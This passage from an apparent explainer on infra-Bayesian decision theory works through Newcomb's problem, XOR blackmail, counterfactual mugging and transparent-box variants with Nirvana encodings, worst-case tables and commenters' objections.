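| (π₂, λ) | Take the opaque box | Zero measure |
| (π₂, λ) | Take both boxes | $1,000 with certainty |

The zero measure assigns 0 to every outcome. It represents a logical contradiction and replaces Nirvana. After a payment, the machine returns to its starting set, so it can also model repeated play in which Murphy can choose a new prediction each round.

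Let the loss be 0 for receiving $1,000,000 and 1 for receiving $1,000, the only possible payments. Suppose Murphy starts the machine in (π₁, λ) with probability q. If the agent one-boxes, probability mass q leads to $1,000,000 and the remaining 1 − q vanishes, so the expected loss is q × 0 = 0. If it two-boxes, mass q vanishes and 1 − q leads to $1,000, so the expected loss is 1 − q. Murphy maximizes this by setting q = 0. The worst-case loss is therefore 0 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing, so the agent one-boxes.

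An ordinary Bayesian learner would do equally well here with the hypothesis that taking one box pays a million and taking both pays a thousand, so this problem alone does not establish a need for infra-Bayesian theory. It illustrates how the theory works in a case where the right answer under policy selection is easy to check.

### A predictor that is sometimes wrong

Suppose Omega fills the box correctly with probability p, whichever policy the agent has. The simplest model is that Omega reads the policy perfectly and then makes a random mistake with probability 1 − p. The hard-coded policy still has to match the agent's own, and the mistakes go into ν. A contradiction of the hard-coded policy leads to Nirvana, while a wrongly filled box leads to an ordinary payment. (If a wrongly filled box led to Nirvana, both policies would have some chance of infinite reward, and the agent could not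 rank them.)

One-boxing is now worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth

p × $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,001,000 = $1,001,000 − p × $1,000,000.

One-boxing is better if p exceeds 0.5005, which is also the threshold for evidential decision theory. If p = 0.6, one-boxing is worth $600,000 and two-boxing is worth $401,000. If p = 0.5, they are worth $500,000 and $501,000, so an agent takes both boxes when the predictor is no more accurate than chance.

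The agent may not know p exactly. Suppose it knows only that the accuracy lies between p_low and p_high. For a one-boxer, the worst case is the lowest accuracy, because a mistake costs it the million. For a two-boxer it is the highest, because only a mistake would give it the million. The agent therefore one-boxes if

p_low + p_high > 1.001.

If the accuracy is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.9, one-boxing guarantees an average of $300,000 and two-boxing guarantees $101,000, so the agent one-boxes. A Bayesian who estimated the accuracy at the midpoint, 0.6, would also one-box. If the accuracy could be anything from 0 to 1, the guarantees are $0 and $1,000, and the agent takes both boxes, just as it did when it was completely uncertain about the contents. The theory recommends one-boxing only if the agent has some evidence that Omega can predict it.

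### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without seeing what the other does. Suppose each receives $300 if both cooperate and $100 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives $400 and the cooperator nothing. Defecting therefore pays $100 more whatever the other player does.

Suppose the other player is an exact copy of the agent, running the same program on the same observations. Like the contents of Omega's box, the copy's action depends on the agent's policy, but the agent cannot influence it. The encoding has one environment in which the copy cooperates and another in which it defects. In both, the agent reaches Nirvana if its action differs from the copy's.

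| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $300 | Nirvana | $300 |
| Defect | Nirvana | $100 | $100 |

The agent cooperates. Without Nirvana, the worst cases would be $0 for cooperating and $100 for defecting, so it would defect.

If a less reliable copy takes the agent's action with probability r and the opposite action otherwise, cooperating is worth $300r and defecting is worth $100r + $400(1 − r) = $400 − $300r. Cooperation is better if r exceeds 2/3. This threshold is higher than in Newcomb's problem because the temptation to defect is large compared with the gain from mutual cooperation.

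The two players must also receive the same observations. If the agent learns that it is player 1 and the copy learns that it is player 2, a policy specifies an action for each role. An agent that is certain to be player 1 never acts as player 2, so it cannot contradict a prediction about what it would do in that role. Murphy can let the copy defect without risking Nirvana, and the agent defects too.

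### Why the policies are deterministic

Appel and Kosoy restrict the agent to deterministic policies partly because the encoding, which uses infinite reward, fails for randomized ones. An agent that one-boxed with probability ½ would contradict either prediction half the time. Its expected reward would be infinite in both environments, so it would prefer tossing a coin to any deterministic policy.

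Hard-coding the probabilities causes a different problem. If the prediction is "one-box with probability 0.01", taking one box does not contradict it. Murphy could use that prediction even against an agent that one-boxes every time, and Omega would then almost always leave the box empty.

Appel and Kosoy also did not want to assume that an agent has a source of random bits that nothing else can observe. A nanobot, for example, might have room only for a fast, insecure random-number generator. Their model places the generator in the environment, so the agent's policy specifies only whether to consult it and what to do after each result. That policy is deterministic, so Omega can read it.

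If Omega can also predict the generator's output, randomizing doesn't help the agent. If it can't, the best policy depends on how Omega treats an agent that randomizes. Let q be the probability that the agent's policy assigns to one-boxing.

Omega might run its simulation with an independent random number generator and fill the box if the copy one-boxes. If the agent one-boxes with probability q, the box is also full with probability q, and the agent's expected payoff is q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000. This is highest at q = 1, so the agent should one-box every time.

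Omega might instead fill the box whenever one-boxing is more likely than two-boxing. The agent can then do slightly better by randomizing. With q = 0.51, the box is certain to be full and the agent takes the extra $1,000 in 49% of cases, for an average of $1,000,490. If Omega left the box empty for any agent that randomized, a randomizing agent would average less than $1,000.

Hidden randomness matters more in a puzzle called Death in Damascus. Death predicts which of two cities the agent will be in and waits there. An agent that picks a city deterministically always meets Death, while an agent that flips a fair coin whose outcome Death cannot foresee escapes half the time. Appel and Kosoy's model also covers an agent without such a coin.

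### How much Nirvana has to be worth

In 2020, Appel and Kosoy considered giving Nirvana either infinite reward or a reward of 1, the ordinary maximum per step, at every later step. They preferred the finite version for its elegance and its closer link to learning theory, but it covers fewer problems, so they developed the infinite version first.

Either version is enough for the opaque-box problem. If utilities are scaled so that $1,001,000 is worth 1 and $0 is worth 0, a one-boxer gets 0.999 if the prediction is correct and 1 if the agent reaches Nirvana. A two-boxer gets 0.001 if the prediction is correct and 1 in Nirvana. In both cases, Murphy prefers a correct prediction because it gives the agent less utility.

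The two versions can differ when Omega acts on its prediction long before the agent makes its choice. Suppose the agent will choose between A and B on day 51. Omega pays the agent an allowance of 1 on each of the first 50 days if it predicts A, and nothing if it predicts B. There are no other rewards. Each day counts for 0.9 times as much as the day before, and the total is scaled so that receiving 1 every day forever is worth 1. The allowance is then worth 0.995.

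An agent that will choose A values the arrangement at 0.995 if Nirvana's reward is infinite, because Murphy then has to make Omega predict correctly. If Nirvana is instead worth 1 a day from day 51, it adds only 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.005, to the total, so Murphy prefers to have Omega predict B, withhold the allowance and let the agent reach Nirvana afterwards. The agent would then value the arrangement at 0.005 and give it up for a guaranteed 0.01.

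The zero measure in a supra-POMDP is also finite but avoids this problem. Because a contribution assigns its numbers to complete histories, a contradiction on day 51 removes the whole history, including the first 50 days. The removed history counts as if the agent had received 1 every day from the start. Murphy again does better with a correct prediction, and the agent values the arrangement at 0.995.

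Rare contradictions remain a problem for both finite versions. If the agent has only a 1% chance of exposing a false prediction, the contradiction can add at most 0.01 to its expected utility. Murphy will still choose the false prediction if it takes away more than 0.01 in the other 99% of cases. Infinite reward rules out a false prediction whenever the chance of exposing it is above zero.

Infinite reward rules out randomized policies. It also complicated the original proofs, which used measures with negative parts in intermediate steps. A negative amount of Nirvana would be worth minus infinity, so the definitions had to exclude it.

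### The charge that Nirvana is a hack

Some readers find it contrived that an agent should take one box because impossible cases are assigned infinite value. One commenter asked why anyone would assign that value, only for Murphy to ignore those cases, when one could simply exclude them. On this view, the theory contributes nothing to the solution, because it yields one-boxing only after someone has built that answer into the problem.

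David Matolcsi, who has also criticized infra-Bayesianism more broadly, raises a milder form of the objection in *A Very Non-Technical Introduction to Infra-Bayesianism* (2023). In his description, one of the agent's hypotheses is that all its losses are wiped out forever if Murphy leaves the box empty and the agent one-boxes anyway. Matolcsi calls including this hypothesis "kind of hacky", though less so in the more general framework that uses measures instead of probability distributions. A reader asked him why measures make it less hacky, and why wiping out losses is any less contrived than infinite utility.

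The zero transitions in the supra-POMDP suggest an answer. A probability distribution has to add up to 1, so every action must lead to some outcome, and someone has to invent an outcome for contradictions and decide what it is worth. A contribution, however, can add up to less than 1, so a contradiction can lead to no outcome at all, and the calculation multiplies its losses by zero. Kosoy made much the same point in reply to the commenter, saying that the agent doesn't need Nirvana if the transition can vanish.

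Using measures removes the need for an extra outcome, but it does not explain why a contradiction should count as good. Counting missing mass as the best possible result is a choice in the agent's favour. With non-negative utilities and no added constant, missing mass would count as the worst result. Murphy would then steer towards contradictions, every policy would have a worst-case value of 0, and the agent would have no reason to prefer one box.

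In a retrospective comment on the founding post, Appel wrote that the Nirvana trick had gone from a "weird hack that happens to work" to a consequence of making the mathematics as elegant as possible. His argument starts from a third-person hypothesis, which describes whole worlds and treats the agent as one part of them. A first-person hypothesis instead takes a policy as input and returns what might happen to an agent that follows it.

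For Newcomb's problem, the third-person hypothesis can be the set of all mixtures of two worlds, one where the agent one-boxes and the box is full, and one where the agent two-boxes and the box is empty. One obtains a first-person hypothesis by updating this set on the agent having a given policy and then reading off the agent's history. The update removes the worlds that the policy rules out without scaling the remaining measure back up to 1, and the missing measure counts as maximum utility.

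Let q be the probability of the one-boxing world. On the same utility scale as before, the value of one-boxing is 0.999q + (1 − q), which has a minimum of 0.999 at q = 1. The value of two-boxing is 0.001(1 − q) + q, which has a minimum of 0.001 at q = 0. The agent would get the same values with Nirvana worth 1, although neither world includes Nirvana.

The argument depends on leaving the remaining measure unscaled. Scaling it back up would give ordinary conditioning, which can make an agent's low opinion of an action self-confirming. In the cosmic ray problem, an evidential agent believes it would take a certain action only if a cosmic ray had made it malfunction, with bad results. It therefore treats the action as evidence of a bad outcome, never takes it, and never learns that it would have been fine.

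Suppose the agent gives the action a probability of 0.01 and expects a utility of 0.1 if it takes the action and 0.5 if it does not. Ordinary conditioning favours the alternative by 0.5 to 0.1. Without rescaling, the action is worth 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 = 0.991, and the alternative is worth 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.505. The agent therefore takes the action it was confident it would not take, which breaks the self-confirming belief. Some earlier decision theories have a similar feature, such as modal decision theory, in which an agent takes an action if it finds a proof that it will not take that action.

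This tendency to defy predictions hurts the agent if it is too sure of what it will do. Suppose the agent replaced the set of mixtures with a single distribution in which it was 99.99% likely to one-box. One-boxing would be worth about 0.999, but two-boxing would be worth about 0.9999, so the agent would take both boxes. The third-person hypothesis must therefore leave the agent's own policy open, as the set of all mixtures does.

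The derivation is a good reply to the charge that Nirvana is an arbitrary addition. It does not answer the commenter's other complaint, since Omega's accuracy still comes from the hypothesis, which contains only worlds where the prediction and the choice agree. But any decision theory needs some account of what Omega does. Kosoy replied that Newcomb-like problems should test whether an agent can learn this from experience. Matolcsi is unsure about the solution, but he agrees that nobody is born knowing how the game works, and he finds infra-Bayesianism a fairly natural framework for learning it.

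### What remains of the difference from evidential decision theory

Another commenter thought the procedure amounted to evidential decision theory (EDT). An EDT agent that gives zero probability to wrong predictions compares $1,000,000 for one-boxing with $1,000 for two-boxing, and the infra-Bayesian agent compares the same two numbers once Murphy has avoided Nirvana. A proponent who had written an introduction to the theory conceded that in Newcomb's problem the infra-Bayesian agent "lines up exactly like an EDT agent". The two calculations also agree when the predictor has a known accuracy p.

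The proponent replied that the agents treat observations differently. An EDT agent drops the possibilities that its evidence has ruled out, while an infra-Bayesian agent still considers what its policy would have earned in them. This difference has no effect in the opaque-box problem, where the agent sees nothing informative before it chooses, but it does affect the choice in XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging.

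The two agents also need different beliefs even when their choices agree. If an EDT agent is certain that it will one-box, the probability of a full box given two-boxing is undefined, because calculating it requires dividing by zero. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need a probability for its own action, because it compares policies by their worst cases, with Murphy choosing the prediction.

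## XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging

In XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging, the agent makes an observation and then decides whether to hand over money. A policy that looked best beforehand can look foolish after the observation, so these problems test how the agent updates its beliefs as well as how it ranks policies.

### XOR blackmail

There is a 1% chance that an agent's house has termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. A blackmailer finds out whether the termites are there and predicts, without error, how the agent would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. The blackmailer sends the letter if exactly one of these statements is true, and otherwise sends nothing:

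- The house has no termites, and the agent will pay.
- The house has termites, and the agent will not pay.

"XOR" is short for "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. The letter explains the rule, and the agent knows that the blackmailer is honest.

An EDT agent pays because, given the letter, paying implies that the house has no termites and the agent loses $1,000, while refusing implies that the house has termites and the agent loses $1,000,000. A CDT agent refuses because the house either already has termites or doesn't, and paying would leave the agent $1,000 poorer either way.

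Comparing whole policies before any letter arrives gives the following results.

| Policy | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Letter, −$1,000 | No letter, −$1,000,000 | −$10,990 |
| Refuse | No letter, $0 | Letter, −$1,000,000 | −$10,000 |

The policy doesn't affect whether the house has termites, only whether the letter goes to a sound house or an infested one. An agent that would pay loses $990 on average, and the only effect is that it gets the letter when its house is sound instead of when it is infested. Refusing is therefore optimal, even though an agent that refuses can infer from the letter that its house has termites.

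Refusing remains optimal even if the blackmailer makes mistakes. A refuser loses $10,000 on average whatever the blackmailer predicts, and a payer loses the same amount plus $1,000 for each letter. An EDT agent may still pay. If it received a letter from a blackmailer who predicts correctly 99% of the time, it would expect a 50% chance of termites if it refused and about a 0.01% chance if it paid.

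An infra-Bayesian agent can use the same encoding as in Newcomb's problem, with one environment for each policy that the blackmailer might predict. In the newer notation, a final result of $0 has a loss of 0, −$1,000 has a loss of 0.001 and −$1,000,000 has a loss of 1. The worst case is the largest expected loss.

| Agent's policy | Paying hard-coded | Refusing hard-coded | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
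| Pay | 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099 | 0.99 × 0 = 0 (mass 0.01 lost) | 0.01099 |
| Refuse | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 (mass 0.99 lost) | 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | 0.01 |

Suppose the agent would pay but Murphy hard-codes a prediction of refusal. The letter then arrives only if there are termites, which has probability 0.01. Paying contradicts the prediction, which removes that 0.01 of probability mass and the termite damage with it. The remaining 0.99 has no letter and no termites, so the expected loss is 0, and Murphy does better with the correct prediction.

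If the agent would refuse and Murphy hard-codes a prediction of payment, the letter arrives whenever the house is sound. Refusing removes the 0.99 probability mass of that case but leaves the 0.01 in which termites come without a letter. The agent's expected loss from refusing is 0.01 whichever prediction Murphy hard-codes. The agent refuses because this is less than the expected loss of 0.01099 from paying.

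### Counterfactual mugging

Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000 if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid after heads, and nothing otherwise. The agent knows the rules and trusts Omega. The coin lands heads, and Omega asks for the money.

CDT and EDT agents both refuse to pay. Paying cannot cause Omega to hand over the prize, because the coin has already landed heads. Paying also isn't evidence of a better outcome, since the agent has seen the coin. Both agents therefore compare −$100 with $0.

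Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950, compared with $0 for the policy of refusing. An agent that follows the best policy therefore pays.

For the worst-case calculation, let the loss be 0 for receiving $10,000 and 1 for losing $100. Ending with $0 then has a loss of 10,000/10,100, or about 0.990.

| Agent's policy | Paying hard-coded | Refusing hard-coded | Worst case |
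|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 | ½ × 0.990 = 0.495 (mass ½ lost) | 0.5 |
| Refuse | ½ × 0 = 0 (mass ½ lost) | ½ × 0.990 + ½ × 0.990 = 0.990 | 0.990 |

The agent pays, since 0.5 is less than 0.990. (Both problems satisfy pseudocausality, the condition for the encoding to work.)

Murphy only slightly prefers the correct prediction for an agent that pays. Hard-coding a prediction of refusal takes away the $10,000 on tails, but it also creates a contradiction on heads, which counts as receiving the top prize instead of losing $100. If the coin landed heads only 49% of the time, Murphy would do better with the false prediction, and the payer's worst-case loss would be 0.505 instead of the correct 0.49. Paying would still beat refusing, so the agent would make the right choice despite the slightly wrong value. Infinite Nirvana avoids this error in the value.

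Paying can be the better policy even if Omega sometimes predicts wrongly. If Omega predicts either policy correctly with probability p, the expected value of paying is −$50 + p × $5,000 and the expected value of refusing is (1 − p) × $5,000. The agent should therefore pay if p exceeds 0.505.

### Updating a set of distributions

An agent that chose a complete policy at the start and never reconsidered it would not need to update its beliefs, but most agents have to work out what to do as they go along. An agent can end up abandoning its own plan if it updates its credal set in the obvious way, by conditioning each distribution on the observation and then applying maximin to the results.

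Appel and Kosoy illustrate the problem with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands, says "heads" or "tails", and receives a reward. It has complete Knightian uncertainty about which of two environments it is in, Copy or Reverse Heads.

| Coin and call | Reward in Copy | Reward in Reverse Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, calls "heads" | 1 | 0 |
| Heads, calls "tails" | 0 | 1 |
| Tails, calls "heads" | 0 | 0.5 |
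| Tails, calls "tails" | 1 | 0.5 |

Calling "tails" when the coin lands tails helps in Copy and does no harm in Reverse Heads. The best call after heads is less obvious. If the agent always calls "tails", its expected reward is 0.5 in Copy and 0.75 in Reverse Heads. If it matches the coin, the expected rewards are 1 and 0.25. The agent plans to call "tails" every time because the worst case is then 0.5 rather than 0.25.

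If the coin lands heads and the agent conditions each environment separately, each call earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. Both calls therefore have a worst case of 0, and the agent no longer prefers either one.

A commenter on the founding post suggested a change that makes matters worse, in which calling "heads" after heads in Reverse Heads earns 0.1 instead of 0. Always calling "tails" is still the best plan, with a worst case of 0.5, compared with 0.3 for matching the coin. But after heads, separate conditioning gives "heads" a worst case of 0.1 and "tails" a worst case of 0. The agent therefore abandons the plan and calls "heads" after heads, which lowers its guaranteed average from 0.5 to 0.3.

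Murphy has to choose one environment for the whole game. Copy is bad for an agent that calls "tails" after heads, but it also gives that agent a high reward when the coin lands tails. Conditioning each environment separately discards this reward, so Murphy can choose Copy after heads without having to give the agent the high reward on tails.

The infra-Bayesian update keeps the information that separate conditioning throws away. It acts on the pairs of a measure and a constant that make up an infradistribution, written here as (m, b), in three steps:

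1. Remove from m every history that the observation rules out, and leave the rest as it is. A distribution that gave the observation a probability of 0.5 keeps a mass of 0.5, and one that gave it a probability of 0.01 keeps 0.01.
2. Add to b the expected utility that the removed histories would have contributed, given what the agent would have done in them.
3. Subtract the same amount from every constant and divide every pair by the same number, to bring the set back to the standard scale.

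If h is the observed history and U is the utility function, the first two steps turn (m, b) into

(m restricted to h, b + Σ m(x)U(x)),

where the sum runs over the histories x that h rules out. The third step cannot change the agent's choice, because it treats every pair alike.

In the original version of the example, the agent calls "tails" when the coin lands tails. The constant is therefore ½ × 1 = 0.5 in Copy and ½ × 0.5 = 0.25 in Reverse Heads. The mass left on heads is ½ in both.

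| Call after heads | Copy | Reverse Heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | ½ × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | ½ × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | ½ × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | ½ × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent calls "tails", as it planned. The worst cases are the same numbers that it calculated before the toss.

In the third step, the agent subtracts the worst-case value it would get if everything after the observation went as badly as possible, with utility 0. This value is the smaller constant, 0.25. If everything went as well as possible, with utility 1, the worst-case value would be the smaller of 0.5 + 0.5 and 0.5 + 0.25, which is 0.75. The agent then divides by the difference between the two values, 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Calling "heads" is now worth 0 and calling "tails" is worth 0.5.

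This difference is denoted P. If the set contains only one probability distribution, P is the ordinary probability of the observation and the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule. With a larger set, P measures how much the agent's guarantee still depends on what happens after the observation. An agent with several hypotheses multiplies the weight of each by its P, much as a Bayesian multiplies by the likelihood. If nothing can affect the agent's utility any more under a hypothesis, its P is 0 and so its weight becomes zero.

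### The update applied to the two problems

In counterfactual mugging, the agent observes heads, which has probability ½ in both environments. Tails would have brought $10,000 in the environment where Omega predicts payment, so this environment gets a constant of $5,000. The environment where Omega predicts refusal gets a constant of $0.

| Hard-coded policy | Mass left after heads | Constant from tails | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
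|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.5 | $5,000 | 0.5 × (−$100) + $5,000 = $4,950 | Nirvana |
| Refuse | 0.5 | $0 | Nirvana | 0.5 × $0 + $0 = $0 |

Murphy avoids Nirvana, so paying is worth $4,950 and refusing is worth $0. The agent pays, even though it has seen the coin and knows it will not receive the prize.

In XOR blackmail, the observation is the letter, and its probability depends heavily on the hard-coded policy.

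| Hard-coded policy | Mass left after the letter | Constant from no letter | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.99 | 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,000 | 0.99 × (−$1,000) − $10,000 = −$10,990 | Nirvana |
| Refuse | 0.01 | 0.99 × $0 = $0 | Nirvana | 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) + $0 = −$10,000 |

The agent refuses. (The theory requires constants of at least zero. Adding $1,000,000 to every outcome would achieve that and raise both values by the same amount.)

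Leaving out parts of the update shows what each part contributes. In the table below, "rescaling" means dividing each environment's remaining measure by its own total so that it sums to 1 again.

| Method | Blackmail: pay | Blackmail: refuse | Mugging: pay | Mugging: refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling, no constant | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | −$100 | $0 |
| No rescaling, no constant | −$990 | −$10,000 | −$50 | $0 |
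| Rescaling, with constant | −$11,000 | −$1,000,000 | $4,900 | $0 |
| No rescaling, with constant | −$10,990 | −$10,000 | $4,950 | $0 |

Rescaling without a constant gives the values that an EDT agent compares, and leads to the wrong policy in both problems. In counterfactual mugging, the constant alone corrects the mistake, because heads is equally likely under both predictions. XOR blackmail requires both changes. A refuser rarely gets the letter, so rescaling multiplies the refuser's loss by 100 but hardly affects the payer's. Without the constant, the agent would ignore the payer's termite losses, which are as frequent as the refuser's but occur when no letter arrives.

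A CDT agent refuses to pay in XOR blackmail without keeping track of the constant, because it treats the presence of termites as fixed when it compares its actions. It also refuses in counterfactual mugging, because it treats the coin flip as fixed. Refusing gives the best result in XOR blackmail, but in counterfactual mugging it yields $4,950 less on average than paying.

These calculations assume that the agent has the right hypothesis, but someone who asks for $100 and tells a story about a coin is more likely to be a fraud than an honest Omega. Suppose the agent's prior weight is w on an honest Omega and 1 − w on a fraud who asks everyone for $100 and never pays out. The policy of paying is worth w × $4,950 − (1 − w) × $100, so the agent should pay only if w is above about 2%.

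### Dynamic consistency and its price

Appel and Kosoy prove that updating on an observation preserves the agent's earlier preferences about what to do next. If two policies differ only in what the agent does after an observed history h, then after observing h the agent prefers one policy's continuation to the other's exactly when it preferred that whole policy before the observation.

The reason is a simple formula. Let V(π) be the value of the complete policy before the observation, and let Vₕ(π) be the value of its continuation after the update. Then

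V(π) = V₀ + P × Vₕ(π),

where V₀ is the amount subtracted in the third step of the update. In the coin example, always calling "tails" has a value of 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and matching the coin has a value of 0.25 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25. Neither V₀ nor P depends on what the agent does after h. As long as P is positive, a higher value after the update means a higher value before it. (If P is 0, the update is undefined.)

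The drawback is that an infra-Bayesian agent needs more information to update. A Bayesian agent can update without consulting its utility function or considering what it would have done had events gone differently. This is because, under a single distribution, the branches that didn't happen add the same amount to the value of every action. When the agent has a set of distributions, that amount can vary from one distribution to another, and these differences can affect which distribution is worst.

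Suppose that in the coin example the agent has a bad habit of calling "heads" when the coin lands tails. The constant is then 0 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads. After the coin lands heads, calling "heads" is worth 0.5 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads, while calling "tails" is worth 0 in Copy and 0.75 in Reverse Heads. The worst case is 0.25 for "heads" and 0 for "tails", so the agent should call "heads". Without the habit it should call "tails", so the right choice after heads depends on what the agent would have done after tails.

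A change in the utility function can have the same effect. If the agent does not value the reward for matching tails in Copy, the constants are again 0 and 0.25, and it should again call "heads". The infra-Bayesian agent's updated beliefs therefore depend partly on what it wants. Two infra-Bayesians with different goals may need different updated sets even if they started with the same set and saw the same evidence, whereas two Bayesians could share a posterior distribution despite their different goals.

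Appel acknowledged that real agents do not know their whole policy on branches that did not happen and described the requirement as part of a theoretical gold standard. Kosoy expects practical algorithms to use simpler rules. She suspects, for example, that in environments where an agent can always get from any state to any other, it could forget everything except its current state and lose very little expected utility.

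One commenter on the founding post doubted that full dynamic consistency is worth the effort for an agent of limited ability. In his view, the strongest arguments for it involve someone exploiting an inconsistent agent by returning it to roughly where it started, which may never happen to an agent whose picture of the world changes irreversibly. Kosoy saw no reason to weaken a requirement that the theory already meets. That is a fair answer about the mathematics, but the commenter was asking about agents that might not have enough computing power for the full update.

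### Whether an agent that has seen heads should pay

The theorem will not persuade someone who thinks that the earlier ranking should no longer guide the choice once the coin has landed. This person has seen heads and knows that paying will cost $100 and bring nothing in return, because the $10,000 was available only on tails.

Defenders of paying often appeal to commitment. Before the toss, an agent would gladly bind itself to pay if it could, and it could reasonably spend up to $4,950 to do so. CDT and EDT agents would agree, provided that Omega had not yet made its prediction. But in the problem as stated, the agent made no such commitment. One participant in an online discussion asked why a commitment that the agent would have made should matter now. He imagined a version in which the agent is asked to give up a hand if the coin lands heads, and its willingness to do so would have saved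 its life if the coin had landed tails. Most people would be very tempted to keep the hand.

Causal theorists distinguish between a useful disposition and a rational act in Newcomb's problem, and the same distinction applies here. Wolfgang Schwarz, a critic of Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory, calls it standard lore that being irrational would sometimes be better. In one of his examples, Stormy considers blackmailing Donald over his indiscretion. If Donald exposed her as a blackmailer, his indiscretion would also become public, so once she has threatened him he does better to pay. If she knew that he would expose her anyway, she would not blackmail him. On the standard view, it is therefore good for Donald to be someone who would refuse, but refusing is still not rational after the threat.

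The standard view fits counterfactual mugging well. It is harder to use against refusing to pay in XOR blackmail, because paying does the agent no good even after the letter has arrived. Only someone who chooses actions because they are evidence of good outcomes would see a reason to pay.

Kosoy answered a version of the objection when the commenter who had modified the coin example asked why the agent's earlier self should be right and its later self wrong. She replied that one could also ask why, if priors are subjective, Bayes' rule should make today's beliefs follow from yesterday's. An update rule, she said, specifies how an agent's later selves would have to reason to act as well as possible by its present standards. For a credal set, the infra-Bayesian update is the rule that does this. It also suits learning theory, which measures an agent's regret from the point of view of its prior.

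She allowed for exceptions. An agent may have good reason to trust its later judgement more than its present one, for instance if it will have run more computations by then. But seeing a coin land heads is not such an exception, because the earlier self had already considered that outcome and decided what to do about it.

This is a strong argument for anyone designing an agent before the coin is tossed, since the designer's expected gain includes both outcomes. It is weaker for an agent that has already seen heads and does not care what its earlier self, or its designer, would have wanted. The infra-Bayesian agent differs because the constant term makes it keep counting the tails branch after it sees heads.

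*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes a harder case, in which Omega returns a week after the first payment and asks for money again, explaining that it is using the same coin flip. The prior still gives heads and tails equal probability, so the same calculation still favours paying. With a new flip each week, payers would average $4,950 a week, and nearly all of them would soon be richer than refusers. With a single flip, an agent that saw heads in the first week will never receive anything, and after a year of weekly payments it will be $5,200 poorer. Defenders of paying can therefore no longer argue that it works out in the long run, and have to say that the agent should go on caring about tails however long it has known that the coin landed heads.

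An agent can also give partial weight to the lost branch. Suppose it multiplies what it would have gained on tails by a factor k between 0 and 1. It pays if k × $10,000 exceeds $100, so in the standard problem k only has to be above 0.01. If the prize were $101, k would have to be above 0.99. The infra-Bayesian update corresponds to k = 1, so even with the $101 prize the agent would pay $100 after heads, although the expected value of this policy before the toss was only 50 cents.

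## Transparent boxes and an exact predictor

The encoding that works for Newcomb's problem with an opaque box, XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging fails for the version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. In this version, the agent sees whether the million is there before it chooses, and Omega still predicts without error. Kosoy's claim on AXRP that infra-Bayesianism solves the paradoxes therefore needs a qualification.

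The agent now needs a plan for seeing the million and a plan for seeing an empty box, which gives four policies. "One-box only if full" means taking one box if the million is there and both boxes if it isn't. "One-box only if empty" means the reverse. The other two policies are to always one-box and to always two-box, regardless of what the agent sees.

The problem has two versions. In the empty-box version, Omega leaves the box empty if the agent would two-box on seeing it empty, and otherwise fills it. In the full-box version, Omega fills the box if the agent would one-box on seeing it full, and otherwise leaves it empty.

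| Policy | Empty-box version | Full-box version |
|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | Full box, $1,000,000 | Full box, $1,000,000 |
| One-box only if full | Empty box, $1,000 | Full box, $1,000,000 |
| One-box only if empty | Full box, $1,001,000 | Empty box, $0 |
| Always two-box | Empty box, $1,000 | Empty box, $1,000 |

A CDT agent takes both boxes whatever it sees, because the money is already in front of it, so it gets $1,000 in either version. EDT sometimes gives no answer. In the full-box version, a full box means Omega has foreseen one-boxing, so two-boxing has probability zero and the agent cannot condition on it. If Omega made very rare mistakes, the EDT agent could condition on two-boxing, and it would take both boxes too.

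### The empty-box version

The best policy here is to one-box only if the box is empty. An agent with this policy would leave with nothing if it saw an empty box, but Omega never shows it one. The agent finds the million and takes the extra $1,000 as well.

The encoding from the opaque-box problem, now with four environments instead of two, finds this policy.

| Agent's policy | "Always one-box" hard-coded | "Only if full" hard-coded | "Only if empty" hard-coded | "Always two-box" hard-coded | Worst case |
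|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | Nirvana | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| One-box only if full | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| One-box only if empty | Nirvana | Nirvana | $1,001,000 | Nirvana | $1,001,000 |
| Always two-box | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Each policy's worst-case payoff equals its payoff in the real problem. Murphy would like to show the agent an empty box, but that requires a prediction that the agent will two-box when it sees one. An agent that one-boxes on seeing an empty box contradicts that prediction.

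### The full-box version

In the full-box version, the two policies that one-box on a full box win $1,000,000. The worst-case calculation uses a loss of 0 for $1,000,000, 0.999 for $1,000 and 1 for $0. A contradiction removes all the probability mass, so it also has a loss of 0.

| Agent's policy | "Always one-box" hard-coded | "Only if full" hard-coded | "Only if empty" hard-coded | "Always two-box" hard-coded | Worst case | Real loss |
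|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 (contradiction) | 1 | 0 |
| One-box only if full | 0 | 0 | 0 (contradiction) | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0 |
| One-box only if empty | 0 (contradiction) | 0 (contradiction) | 1 | 0 (contradiction) | 1 | 1 |
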